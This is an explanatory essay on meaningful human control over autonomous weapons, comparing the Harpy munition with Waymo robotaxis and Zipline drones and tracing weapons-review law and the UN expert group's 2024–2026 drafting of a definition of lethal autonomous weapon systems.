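# Meaningful human control and the line between autonomous machines and weapons

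## The judgement to be made and the ideas it needs

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people understand a use of force, exercise judgement over it and are able to intervene, though how much of each is enough is disputed. The phrase is used in the debate over autonomous weapons, which find and strike targets by themselves once somebody has switched them on. Many civilian machines now also sense their surroundings, classify what they find and act on the result without anyone directing each step, so the same concern applies to them.

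Harpy is a loitering munition, a cross between a drone and a missile that flies over an area until it finds something to hit. It hunts enemy air-defence radars by their radio emissions. Its Israeli manufacturer, IAI, calls it "fully autonomous" in a sales brochure, *HARPY* (2025), and lists the steps as searching, identifying, acquiring, attacking and destroying. IAI also advertises that the crew can launch it without prior intelligence on the target's location.

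Alphabet's Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo (2026) describes a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, precise enough to distinguish a pedestrian from a vehicle close by. Software then predicts the paths that each car, cyclist or pedestrian might take and, by Waymo's account, works out the exact trajectory, speed, lane and steering the taxi needs. Fox News reported in August 2026 that the onboard computer does this in milliseconds, without waiting for the cloud or a remote driver. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, put the fleet at roughly 4,000 cars. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reported 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September.

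Zipline flies groceries, restaurant meals and prescriptions. According to Arizona Daily Star's *Zipline proposes up to 65,000 daily drone deliveries over Tucson*, its drone weighs about 55 pounds and can carry another 8. When an order arrives, the drone leaves its docking tower, climbs to about 330 feet, flies at around 70 mph to collect the cargo, and finally hovers over the customer's address and lowers the parcel on a tether. The company wants permission from the US Federal Aviation Administration for up to 130,000 deliveries a day across Phoenix and Tucson, as reported by Walsh (2026), in *Zipline Seeks FAA Approval For 130,000 Daily Drone Deliveries In Arizona*. (The Tucson half is on pause, according to KGUN 9's *Zipline seeks FAA approval to expand commercial drone deliveries in Arizona*.)

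We have to judge which of these three machines are weapons and which are under human control. A weapon is anything that somebody designs, intends or uses to injure or kill people or to damage things. Harpy is obviously a weapon, and the other two could become weapons if somebody used them to cause such harm. Control is harder to judge, because nobody steers any of the three from moment to moment. Technical sophistication doesn't separate them as one might expect, either. The taxi has to tell cyclists from pedestrians and anticipate both, while Harpy, the most dangerous of the three, has the simplest task because it only has to recognise a radar signal.

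### Automation and autonomy

Many everyday machines are automated. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, an argument by a US Army lawyer about military AI, lists anti-lock brakes, washing machines that weigh their load, thermostats, cruise control and paper shredders. Cottier (2023), in *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)*, a report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, makes the usual distinction between an automatic system, which runs a process programmed in advance and is therefore totally predictable, and an autonomous one, which goes beyond that. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous systems more broadly, as those that operate without human intervention, based on interaction with their environment (ICRC, 2019).

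The two tests give different answers for the landmine. Its mechanism is very simple and predictable, since pressure sets off the charge. Yet the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) treats mines that their victims set off as rudimentary autonomous weapons, because the soldier who lays one does not know who will step on it, or when. For judging weapons, this uncertainty about the victim matters more than the predictability of the mechanism, which is a good reason not to spend long on whether a given machine is "truly" autonomous or "merely" automatic, or on whether it contains any AI.

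It is more useful to ask how much the machine does without a person and which tasks it does that way. On the first question, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* places weapons on a spectrum according to how much control the operator has over identifying, tracking and engaging a target. On the second, a weapon's critical functions are identifying, selecting and engaging a target. Navigation is not one of them, so autonomy in navigation alone does not make a weapon autonomous in the ICRC's sense.

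A fire-and-forget homing missile flies entirely by itself once launched, but, as Cottier points out, a person has already decided which target, or which specific group of targets, it is to hit. Harpy also flies by itself, and IAI also describes it as "fire and forget", but it selects its own target, so no person need have picked out the radar it dives on.

By the same test, the taxi and the delivery drone have much autonomy in navigation and none in targeting, since they have no targets. This offers only limited reassurance, because sorting sensor data into "pedestrian" and "vehicle" is the kind of task that a targeting system also performs. The taxi classifies pedestrians to avoid hitting them, but whether it avoids them depends on how the rest of its software uses the classification.

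Autonomy can also vary within a single product. IAI sells a smaller munition, Mini Harpy, as both "Fully Autonomous" and "MITL" (man in the loop). Just Security cites the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission alone but, according to Anduril's chief executive in 2023, attacks only after an operator makes the final decision. A reviewer therefore has to judge a machine in a particular mode of use rather than by its model name.

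### In, on and out of the loop

Officials usually describe human involvement by where a person stands in relation to a decision loop. Cottier gives the common definitions. With a human *in the loop*, the weapon engages only targets that a person has decided to engage. With a human *on the loop*, the weapon selects and engages targets while a person supervises and can halt it. At least 30 countries have defensive systems of this kind, because incoming fire arrives too fast for anyone to approve each shot. With a human *out of the loop*, the weapon selects and engages targets and nobody can intervene.

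Whether a person is in the loop depends on which loop is meant. DiNapoli's example is adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. If the loop is driving the car, the driver is in it, but if the loop is keeping a distance from the next vehicle, the same driver is only on it. The robotaxi raises the same problem. Its passenger is in the loop for the trip, having chosen the destination, but has no part in the loop for a lane change.

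The label can also change during an operation. *Principles into Practice*, a teaching card on military ethics, makes the general point that human involvement can shift partway through. For example, according to Horowitz (2025) in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an operator normally controls the Phalanx, a US Navy gun that defends ships against missiles and aircraft at close range. When more threats come in than a person can track, the operator switches the gun to an automatic mode and it engages them itself, so the label changes even though the gun and the operator are the same.

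The more serious defect is that the labels show where a person stands in relation to the loop, but not whether that person knows anything, has time to think or could change the result. DiNapoli contrasts a person in the loop who understands the inputs and can shape the outputs with one who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on. His real example is C-RAM, a US Army gun that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds. A human operator certifies the target but has little time to do so before the gun fires hundreds of rounds, and a former operator said that this kind of involvement "starts to reach the limits" of human reaction. Some commentators would say that the operator is out of the loop altogether. A person who supervises the machine may have just as little control. In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, Holland Michel (2026) warns against treating a kill switch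 as control when the user will never touch it.

Looking only at the person at the console also overlooks whoever designed it. In 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore and ten sailors died. The bridge was full of sailors, so humans were clearly "in the loop", and the Navy's investigation blamed the crew. But the National Transportation Safety Board, as DiNapoli recounts, found that the design of the touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. Steering control had passed unintentionally from one station to another, and the crew were confused about who had it.

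Horowitz thinks a person can have some control over a weapon from outside the loop, even though being in the loop may give a person no real control. He worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the American policy on autonomous weapons in 2023, and he argues that talk of a loop falsely implies continuous oversight, which even many conventional weapons lack. In his account, people exercise judgement earlier, when a commander authorises force and an operator launches the weapon, and a missile that nobody can overrule after launch may still carry out an informed human decision. Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, also argues that weapons operating without human input or oversight at the time of attack can be permissible. Horowitz's argument suits his wish for the Pentagon to field such weapons faster, but it still seems right as far as it goes. A commander who sends Harpy over an empty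 stretch of desert, knowing what radars are there, may well have weighed the possible strikes more carefully than a C-RAM operator can weigh any single shot. The argument leaves open how much the commander has to know beforehand and how long that knowledge stays reliable.

### Four rules of war

International humanitarian law, or the rules of war, applies in armed conflict. It governs weapons of every kind, including autonomous weapons, though it does not mention them by name. The ICRC's 2026 paper sets out the four rules that matter for what follows.

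Distinction is the duty to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers who are surrendering, or whose wounds have put them out of action, must not be attacked either. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A military radar generally meets that test by its nature. A hotel may meet it while troops are staying there and stop meeting it when they leave. This is why a weapon that targets radars raises fewer problems than one that targets trucks.

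The rule of proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Whether an attack complies depends on what was foreseeable when people planned and launched it. No formula converts civilian lives into military advantage, so somebody has to judge whether the expected harm would be excessive.

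The rules on precautions in attack require attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm down, and give warning where circumstances permit. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances. If attackers learn that the target is not military, or that the civilian harm would be excessive, they must cancel or suspend the attack wherever feasible. This duty is hard to apply to a weapon that nobody can call back, and in the ICRC's view an attacker may sometimes have to choose a different weapon for that reason.

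States that have joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, must conduct a legal review when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon. The review determines whether the law would forbid the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. States must review the weapon again after any modification that alters its function or effects, so one whose software keeps learning could need repeated reviews.

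All four rules address people, which makes Harpy a difficult case because its user does not know which radar it will strike, or exactly when or where. The ICRC concludes that the user must be satisfied in advance that *every* strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and time it is active, would be lawful. It also concludes that only strict limits on the weapon's use make such an assessment possible, and it wants a new treaty to impose them. Horowitz, whose position is otherwise nearly the opposite, also puts the decisive human judgement before launch. They disagree about how tightly somebody must confine the weapon for that early judgement to count.

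### The order of the judgement

The ideas above give a set of questions to put to any machine, in this order:

1. Is it a weapon, by design, by intention or by use?
2. If it is, does it identify, select and engage targets without a person intervening?
3. What standard of human control should it meet?
4. What limits did people set beforehand on its targets, area, duration and number of strikes?
5. Does the person in charge have the information, the time and the working means to intervene?
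6. What misuse is it open to, whether by someone who holds the machine or by someone who reaches it over a network?

Taking the questions in this order saves work. Whether a machine selects its own targets matters here only if it is a weapon, and we need a standard before we can judge whether a set of limits is adequate. The first two questions are quick to answer for Harpy. Just Security calls it "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, and that qualification is about right. Most of the argument over Harpy therefore concerns the third, fourth and fifth questions.

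For the robotaxi and the delivery drone in ordinary service, the answer to the first question is "no", so they fall under road and aviation regulators rather than weapons law. The later questions still apply in civilian form. For example, a driverless car needs limits on where it may drive and some way for people to stop it. Misuse matters more for these two than for almost any single munition, because thousands of machines may share one operator and one network. Misuse can also change the first answer, since a delivery drone becomes a weapon once somebody uses it as one, whatever Zipline intended.

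## Deciding whether a machine is a weapon

Whether a delivery drone is a weapon depends on whether we judge it by what Zipline designed it to do, what the person in charge of it intends, how that person uses it, or what it is capable of. A Harpy drone diving on a radar is a weapon by all four tests. A drone carrying groceries over Phoenix meets only the capability test, since it is heavy and fast enough to kill somebody.

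International law doesn't settle which test to apply, because no treaty contains a general definition of "weapon". Additional Protocol I requires legal review of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" but doesn't define those terms, so states have written their own definitions. The ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (2006) collects several, which rest on different tests. A Belgian order covers munitions and weapon systems "designed to put out of combat persons and/or materiel". Norway's directive covers whatever is "particularly suited for use in combat", which is closer to a capability test. A 2005 Australian defence instruction covers instruments of combat "used to destroy, injure, defeat or threaten", where "used" probably refers to what such instruments are generally for rather than to any single act.

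Even the American services define weapons differently. The U.S. Department of Defense (2017) set out their definitions in reply to a questionnaire from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The 1979 edition of Army Regulation 27-53, which the Army replaced in 2019, covers devices with "an intended effect of injuring, destroying, or disabling" enemy people or property. The Navy's definition is also based on intended effect, whereas the Air Force's covers devices "designed to" kill, injure, damage or temporarily incapacitate.

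The choice of verb matters when a force buys a civilian machine and plans to attack with it unmodified. Suppose a unit buys ordinary delivery drones to crash them into enemy antennas. The drones are weapons under the Army's wording as soon as the unit has that plan, but not under the Air Force's wording, read literally, because nobody designed them for that use.

### Strengths and weaknesses of the four tests

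Design is the easiest test to apply before anyone gets hurt, because a reviewer can read the specification and inspect the machine. It also lets the law distinguish between devices with similar effects. The international protocol on blinding lasers, for example, bans lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. A military rangefinder may also damage an eye, but the ban doesn't cover it, and its users must take feasible precautions against blinding anyone. The weakness of the design test is that people find new uses for things after they leave the factory. The test misses the drones bought to crash into antennas, and it still counts a museum's cannon as a weapon although nobody will fire it again.

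Judging by intention classifies those drones correctly and also separates an attack from an accident. But intentions are private, and the maker, the buyer and the user may each have a different one. Armed forces deal with this by requiring people to state the intention in writing. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, a Navy command that requests a legal review has to describe exactly how it plans to use the weapon, and the Air Force asks for a statement of the intended use and the reasonably anticipated effects. A private citizen doesn't file such a statement, so a court has to infer the intention from what the person did.

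How people actually use a machine is the best evidence of whether it is a weapon, and a manufacturer's brochure can't outweigh it. But this evidence comes too late for prevention, and a state that waited for it could never review a weapon before someone used it.

An inspector can establish a machine's capability early, without knowing anyone's plans. A US government purchasing rule, *16-5. Explosives, Toxins, and Ammunition Definitions*, relies partly on capability when it defines a weapon to include anything "readily capable of" causing death or serious bodily injury. Many ordinary objects meet that definition. The rule makes an exception for pocket knives with blades shorter than 2½ inches, even though they can kill. The exception is probably based on purpose, since people carry pocket knives to open parcels.

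It therefore seems best to count a machine as a weapon if it meets the test of design, intention or use, and to use capability only to identify the machines whose misuse would do the most harm.

### Mines, booby-traps and "other devices"

Treaties don't define weapons in general, but some define particular kinds. Amended Protocol II, a 1996 agreement under the UN convention on conventional weapons, defines three: mines, booby-traps and "other devices". The *Commander's Handbook* (2022) of the U.S. Navy, Marine Corps and Coast Guard gives the protocol's definition of a mine as a munition placed on, under or near the ground and designed to go off when a person or vehicle touches it or comes close. A booby-trap is any device or material that is designed, constructed or adapted to kill or injure, and that works unexpectedly when a person disturbs an apparently harmless object or does something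 apparently safe. "Other devices" are munitions and devices, including improvised explosive devices, that are placed by hand to kill, injure or damage, and that go off manually, by remote control or after a lapse of time.

All three definitions start from design, but they cover much more than what arms factories make. The word "adapted" brings in altered household objects, and a parked van packed with remotely detonated explosives would be an "other device". In both cases, the purpose of the person who altered the object counts, not that of the original manufacturer. But none of the definitions would cover a van that a driver steers into people, since the driver has neither laid a munition nor set a trap.

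### Weapon, weapon system and platform

A machine gun is a weapon. The weapon system is the gun together with whatever it needs to work, such as its mount, sights, sensors, computer and communication links. The platform is the vehicle, ship or aircraft that carries it.

For legal review, the *Commander's Handbook* excludes launch and delivery platforms from the definition of a weapon. This makes sense for an aircraft that may carry a dozen kinds of bomb, because reviewers can examine each bomb separately. They still take some account of the carrier, since a Navy request for review must state whether the weapon is portable, self-propelled or attached to a platform.

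A platform is harder to separate from a weapon when both arrive at the target together. A bomber flies home, but Harpy's airframe hits the radar along with its warhead, so it is natural to call the whole thing a munition. By contrast, a 2011 US Air Force instruction counts even intercontinental ballistic missiles as launch platforms, which presumably leaves the warhead as the weapon. A workable rule for a civilian drone used to cause harm is that it is a platform if it releases something and flies away, and part of the weapon if it strikes the target itself.

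Definitions also differ on how much of the surrounding equipment belongs to the weapon system. The Army's 1979 text includes only components with a "direct injuring or damaging effect", which, read literally, excludes a targeting camera. The Australian instruction includes "targeting devices". Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, uses the application of force as the test. Under this test, autonomous weapon systems are weapons in law because they engage targets directly, whereas decision-support software, which proposes or ranks targets for a person, applies no force itself. Sari's test is clearer, but an Australian reviewer working from the 2005 wording could reasonably insist on examining the software too.

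The main American policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), depends on the same distinctions. It does not apply to autonomous systems that "are not weapon systems", or to "unarmed platforms", whether or not they are autonomous and whether people operate them remotely or from on board. A driverless shuttle that carries staff around a base is therefore outside the directive, however sophisticated its software.

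Two cautions apply to anyone who relies on these exclusions. The same list also leaves out mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and autonomous cyberspace capabilities. Mines are obviously weapons, so the fact that the directive doesn't apply to something is no proof that the thing is harmless. And a platform is unarmed only until somebody arms it, so a reviewer has to look at the particular shuttle in its present condition. (The Geneva negotiating text of June 2026, which Sari quotes, also presupposes an answer to the weapon question, since it describes a combination of "one or more weapons" and other components.)

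### One pickup truck in five situations

The tests are easier to compare on a single object. Take an ordinary pickup truck and change only what people do with it.

| Situation | Design | Intention | Use | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truck is parked | No | No | No | Yes |
| It skids and kills a pedestrian | No | No | No | Yes |
| The driver aims it at a crowd | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Its owner mounts a gun on it, but has not fired | Yes, as modified | Yes | No | Yes |
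| The owner now drives it and fires the gun by remote control | Yes, as modified | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The parked truck shows why capability can't be the definition, since it would turn every car park into an arsenal.

The table has "no" under use for the accident, even though the truck killed somebody, because "use" has to mean use *in order to* injure, kill or damage. If it meant only what the truck did, the answer would be "yes" and every fatal collision would involve a weapon. The use test is therefore the intention test plus an act, so the two tests are not fully independent. The driver may still be guilty of careless or dangerous driving, but a court can decide that without calling the truck a weapon.

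A test based on a machine's design gives the wrong answer when a driver aims a truck at a crowd. The driver's purpose and conduct make the truck a weapon, although nothing about the truck itself has changed since it was parked.

The manufacturer designed the truck to carry loads, but whoever mounted the gun changed the design, and the new design is the one to judge. In the terms of the *Commander's Handbook*, the gun is the weapon and the truck is its delivery platform, although in everyday speech the whole vehicle is a weapon. The difference matters to a reviewer, who has to know what to examine, but much less to an enemy soldier, who may generally attack the armed truck as a single military objective.

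Remote control adds parts to a weapon system but doesn't change whether it is a weapon. If the gunner aims through a camera and fires over a radio link, the gun can't work without the camera, the link and the control station, so all of them belong to the system. Before the gun was mounted, the remotely driven truck was an unarmed platform, and Directive 3000.09 did not apply to it. Mounting the gun ended that exclusion but did not make the truck an autonomous weapon, because a person still picks every target. If software picked the targets, the truck would still be a weapon, but it would need a different kind of scrutiny.

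For weapons review, the most important disagreement is over the armed truck that has not yet fired. It is already a weapon by design and intention, but a definition based only on use would exempt it until it had shot somebody. For criminal law, the important case is the truck driven into a crowd, because a definition based only on design would not cover the attack. The disagreement over the parked truck has little legal effect, except where officials want to control dangerous goods before they know anyone's purpose.

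### The objection that anything can be a weapon

Almost anything can be used as a weapon, which is a good reason to leave capability out of the definition. People sometimes treat it as a reason not to draw the distinction at all, but an object is not a weapon just because it could be used as one. Somebody who throws a brick at a person makes that brick a weapon for that act, but bricks in general remain building material, and selling them is not arms dealing.

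A driver who attacks people with a pickup makes that truck a weapon during the attack, but the thousands of identical trucks that other people own are unaffected. A whole group of machines becomes weapons only if somebody gives the group a lasting harmful purpose, either by producing a version for that purpose or by adopting existing machines for it. If an army orders 500 pickups with gun mounts, those 500 vehicles belong to a weapons programme, but ordinary pickups of the same model do not.

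Calling a civilian machine a weapon before anyone has converted it into one would be of little use, even if it needed very little alteration. A drone that can deliver a parcel to an exact address already does most of what an attacker would want, and people have turned civilian vehicles and drones into weapons. But if every delivery drone counted as a weapon, harmless machines would be sent to weapons reviewers, who would find nothing to assess because nobody would have a plan to harm anyone with them. The concern is how easily someone could convert or misuse the machine, and regulators can require locks, limits and monitoring for that reason without classifying it as a weapon.

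Manufacturers can make the opposite mistake and assume that saying "we don't make weapons" settles the matter. That statement only classifies their products and has no bearing on how much damage somebody could do with them.

### What follows for review, export control and criminal law

Weapons reviewers therefore can't limit themselves to products that arms companies sell as arms. The ICRC interprets the duty to review as covering modified weapons, weapons bought off the shelf, and weapons that are new only to the state acquiring them. The U.S. Army's *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (2019) also covers off-the-shelf purchases, and the Australian Department of Defence requires a review of new or "materially modified" weapons before they enter service. An army therefore needs no weapons review for pickups it buys to move furniture, but if it buys them to carry guns, it has to have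 the armament reviewed. In doubtful cases, the ICRC advises asking the authority that conducts the reviews.

Software may also need review. The 2019 Army regulation covers cyber weapons, and Australia's position, reproduced on the Cyber Policy Portal, is that a cyber capability can be a weapon "in certain circumstances".

Calling something a weapon doesn't make it unlawful. American reviewers ask whether its intended use is calculated to cause superfluous injury, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether the law bans weapons of its class. Most weapons pass this review. Reviewers judge the normal or expected use and need not foresee every abuse, so the armed pickup doesn't fail merely because a soldier could drive it at civilians. They also consider plans for the weapon's use. For example, if the plan for a booby-trap would allow soldiers to attach it to a religious object, which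 Amended Protocol II forbids, the U.S. Department of Defense would expect the reviewing lawyer to advise on training or procedures to prevent that.

Modification in the field is the hardest part in practice. Two US Army officers, McKee and Colclough, explain in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* that if soldiers substantially change a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects, the original legal opinion is no longer valid and a central office must review the weapon again. Moving an approved machine gun from a tripod to a truck bed might not count as a substantial change, but adding software that aims the gun probably would.

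McKee and Colclough discuss a closer case, in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks so that an autonomous weapon no longer recognises them, and soldiers need a software update within hours. They argue that central review can't keep up with such changes, and they want the Army to define "substantial" more strictly and let lawyers in the field do more of the reviewing. One reasonable test is whether the update changes the set of targets. Restoring recognition of the same tanks keeps the weapon's intended use, whereas adding trucks to the list changes it. Even the narrower update needs testing, because software trained to recognise tanks covered in tyres may also mistake a pile of tyres for a tank.

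Export officials often don't need to decide whether something is a weapon. According to Scoop's *Australia*, Australia's Weapons of Mass Destruction Act lets the defence minister block goods that no other control covers if the minister believes or suspects they "would or might be used" in a programme for weapons of mass destruction. The test is the buyer's likely use, so it can stop even an ordinary pump. But it applies only to those programmes, so it would not by itself stop a shipment of pickups to a militia that meant to mount guns on them. Other controls would have to do that, and an official who looked only at the trucks' design would see no reason to apply them.

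Criminal law uses several definitions of a weapon because it covers both attacks and the mere possession of dangerous objects. In an attack, whether an object counts as a weapon depends mainly on how it is used and what the attacker intends. Prosecutors in many US states can charge a driver with assault with a deadly weapon for aiming a car at someone. For possession, legislators need a rule that applies before any attack. The Government of Western Australia's *Weapons* includes among controlled weapons any article "made or modified to be used" to injure or disable a person, or to make someone fear such harm. Firearms and prohibited weapons fall under separate rules. A homemade device can therefore be a controlled weapon even if it isn't on any list.

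Queensland relies on a long list of weapons that includes replica firearms and protective vests, according to the Queensland Law Handbook. A vest can't injure anybody and its maker designed it to save the wearer's life, so it fails all four tests, but it is still legally a weapon in Queensland. Legislators can have good reasons for controlling vests, but a military reviewer would be wrong to classify them as weapons on that basis. Equally, a fleet operator whose vehicles appear on no such list knows only that possessing them is legal, not whether somebody could use them to hurt people.

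## Deciding whether a weapon chooses its own targets

A weapon chooses its own targets if people specify only the kind of target and the weapon finds a particular one itself. The crew of the Harpy munition give it a search area and a library of radar signatures, and it selects which radar to attack. A bomb that flies to set coordinates does not choose its target, because someone has already picked the building there. The hard cases fall between these two, and delegates in Geneva argued for three years over the wording to classify them.

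### Identifying, selecting and engaging

Engaging a target means attacking it, and Sari notes that nobody in the Geneva talks has proposed another meaning. Nearly all the disagreement has been about the other two critical functions.

Sari found five senses of "identify" in the records of the talks. If an army sends a drone to look for rocket launchers, "identify" could mean that its camera picks out an object against the background, or that its software confirms this is the launcher the crew sent it to hit. It could also mean matching the object to a target profile, the stored pattern of sensor data that the drone treats as a target. Sari found that this sense is now the dominant one. Some delegates use the word for work that people finish before launch, such as writing the profile. Lawyers often mean the judgement that an object is a military objective, which no sensor can detect directly.

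Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) explains that a weapon's sensors measure characteristics such as heat, shape, movement or speed. The weapon's software then compares the readings with a stored target profile. Harpy searches its area for radio emissions, compares any it detects with the signatures in its library and, if one matches, attacks without a person confirming the match. A weapon of this type may also have to rank targets when several objects match.

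A match shows only that an object resembles the profile. Mobile rocket launchers are military objectives as a class, but, as Sari points out, that doesn't establish whether a detected object is a launcher or a lorry. Long before the weapon is used, its designers also have to decide how closely an object must resemble the profile to count as a match. A stricter threshold reduces the number of lorries mistaken for launchers but increases the number of launchers missed.

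"Selecting" ordinarily means choosing among candidates, and armed forces do it in stages. In NATO's procedure for planned attacks, political leaders approve the types of target. Staff then research candidates, check the intelligence and the lawfulness of an attack, and rank the targets that remain. Finally, the crew confirm that the object they have found is the one on the list. Targets that turn up unexpectedly go through a faster version. No existing weapon does all of this. Harpy does the last steps, after people have decided that hostile radars are worth attacking and specified how to recognise them.

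People chose the category of target for Harpy and the munition chose the particular radar, so a manufacturer can truthfully say that humans select the targets. It is more useful to ask whether, before the strike, a person had chosen that particular object or only the description it had to fit.

### Three definitions

The ICRC describes autonomous weapons as systems that "select and engage" targets "without human intervention". In 2015 it specified that selecting included searching, detecting, identifying and tracking, so "select and engage" covers the whole process.

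The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Horowitz gives today's precision-guided weapons as an example. The Directive also recognises operator-supervised autonomous weapons, whose operators can watch an engagement and stop it. These still count as autonomous because the operator can stop an attack but does not choose its target.

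The two main American definitions overlap, because "autonomous" depends on what a weapon *can* do and "semi-autonomous" on what people *intend* it to do. A munition that can find its own targets, but that the Army intends to fire only at targets its soldiers have picked, meets both as written. According to Horowitz, senior officials must give some kinds of autonomous weapon two reviews that other weapons don't need, one before the Pentagon starts to acquire them and another before it fields them. The Directive bans none of them, but an office that wants to avoid delay still has a reason to prefer the label "semi-autonomous".

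The UN wording comes from the Group of Governmental Experts, in which states discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The Group calls its text a "characterization", partly because states have not yet agreed what it will be used for. The text lists identification and selection separately, describes a combination of weapons and other components, and expressly excludes cases in which people have determined the specific target. This exclusion brings it close to the American line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, though the Group rejected intention as the test.

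### From the 2024 drafts to paragraph 25

The Group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" after each round of talks. Its core changed as follows.

| Version | What the system does without a person | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | "identify, select and engage a target, or support the accomplishment of these tasks" | |
| November 2024 | "identify and/or select, and engage a target" | The clause on support disappears |
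| May 2025 | "select and engage a target" | "Select" now includes identifying |
| December 2025 | "identify, select, and engage a target" | A system still counts if a person sets the target's parameters |
| June 2026 | The same three verbs | A system doesn't count when people determine the specific target or group of targets |

The clause on support in the first version could have covered software that only proposes targets, so removing it kept decision-support systems out of the definition. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) contains the full December version, which is only a draft, though people still quote it as the UN definition. The June version is also a draft, and it became paragraph 25 of the draft report that the chair circulated in July.

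Paragraph 25 stayed open until the last day. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session on 31 August, the chair lists requests to change several of its phrases. South Africa wanted "positively" before "identify", to demand more certainty about the target. On 3 September, according to the United Nations transcript for that day, the chair asked delegates not to discuss the paragraph yet because it "might also still change". He put a text on the screen the next day and recorded how the Group understood it. The Group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, as he later told states in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. (The chair had proposed stopping the clock, and by the account of Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*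 (2026) the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.)

The key words in the text he presented for adoption are "is capable of", where the June draft had "can". The text also refers to a "specific group of targets". A Greek news report, InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), quotes the agreed description in translation as covering "one or more" weapons that can identify, select and strike a target "with the use of force" and without human intervention. Speech-recognition software produced the UN transcripts, which are not official records. Anyone applying paragraph 25 should therefore take its exact wording from the final report, which UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

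### "Identify" and "and/or"

The chair dropped "identify" in May 2025 because a weapon normally has to identify a target before it can select one. Many delegations liked the shorter wording because fewer verbs leave fewer loopholes. Others replied that identification and selection are distinct phases of targeting, and feared that the change would blur the line between autonomous weapons and ordinary ones. The ICRC, which had once treated identification as part of selection, then proposed restoring the word, with a definition based on profile matching. The word returned in December without the definition, so the Group now names identification as a critical function but does not define it.

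Because the text uses three verbs, it matters whether a weapon has to do all three things to be covered. Supporters of "and/or" wanted a broad text. Supporters of "and" worried that a broad text would restrict weapons that armed forces already use lawfully. They cited the Group's own 2019 conclusions, although Sari points out that the 2019 text says "or". Drafts from December 2025 onwards use "and".

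A definition that joins the functions with "and" excludes a weapon if a person performs just one of them, even nominally. Suppose a machine finds and ranks the targets and an operator taps "approve" for each one. If selecting means giving final approval, the operator has selected every target. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, raises the same worry about decision-support systems in Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?*, asking what would stop the operator from being a rubber stamp.

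Sari accepts the worry but doubts that "and/or" would resolve it. He argues that if people did all the identifying or all the selecting, the machine would only be attacking targets they had already chosen. He would return to two verbs, read "select" broadly, and look at which tasks people and the machine each perform. This is a better approach than debating the conjunction, but it still misses cases where an operator just taps "approve", because approving formally counts as a task. Determining whether a person made the choice requires evidence of what the operator knew and how long they had to decide.

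### "Lethal" and "functionally integrated"

Opponents of the word "lethal" argue that killing is an effect of using a weapon rather than a characteristic of it. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, wants the word removed for this reason. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, the chair tried to reconcile the two sides by keeping "lethal" and defining it as the capacity to cause death, while adding that a system still counts if people can use it without killing anyone. He later dropped the definition as unnecessary but kept the provision about non-lethal use. A munition that only ever destroys unmanned radars can therefore be a "lethal autonomous weapon system", so the word now has little effect on which systems count.

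"Functionally integrated" has been debated less in public, but it could matter more in practice. The December draft applied the phrase to the whole combination of weapons and components, but in June the chair applied it only to the components. On 31 August, some delegations still wanted to delete, move or rephrase it.

The phrase helps to decide how much equipment counts as one system. Suppose a drone finds vehicles and a separate gun fires automatically at whatever the drone reports. Neither is an autonomous weapon alone, because the drone applies no force and the gun identifies nothing, but together they perform all three functions. Sari reads the mention of components as confirming that a system can spread its functions in this way. A manufacturer could still use the word "integrated" to argue that a drone and a gun from different suppliers, joined only by a radio link, are two systems.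 That argument should fail if the gun fires on the drone's report without a person deciding in between.

### The specific target and the specific group

At the Group's meeting in March 2026, some delegations objected that the draft might cover fire-and-forget and homing missiles, which armed forces have used lawfully for decades. A sentence added on 5 March excluded a system when people choose the specific target. By June the exclusion also applied to a "group of targets" and covered choices by those "planning, deciding upon, or carrying out the attack", so the person who chooses the target need not be the one who launches the weapon.

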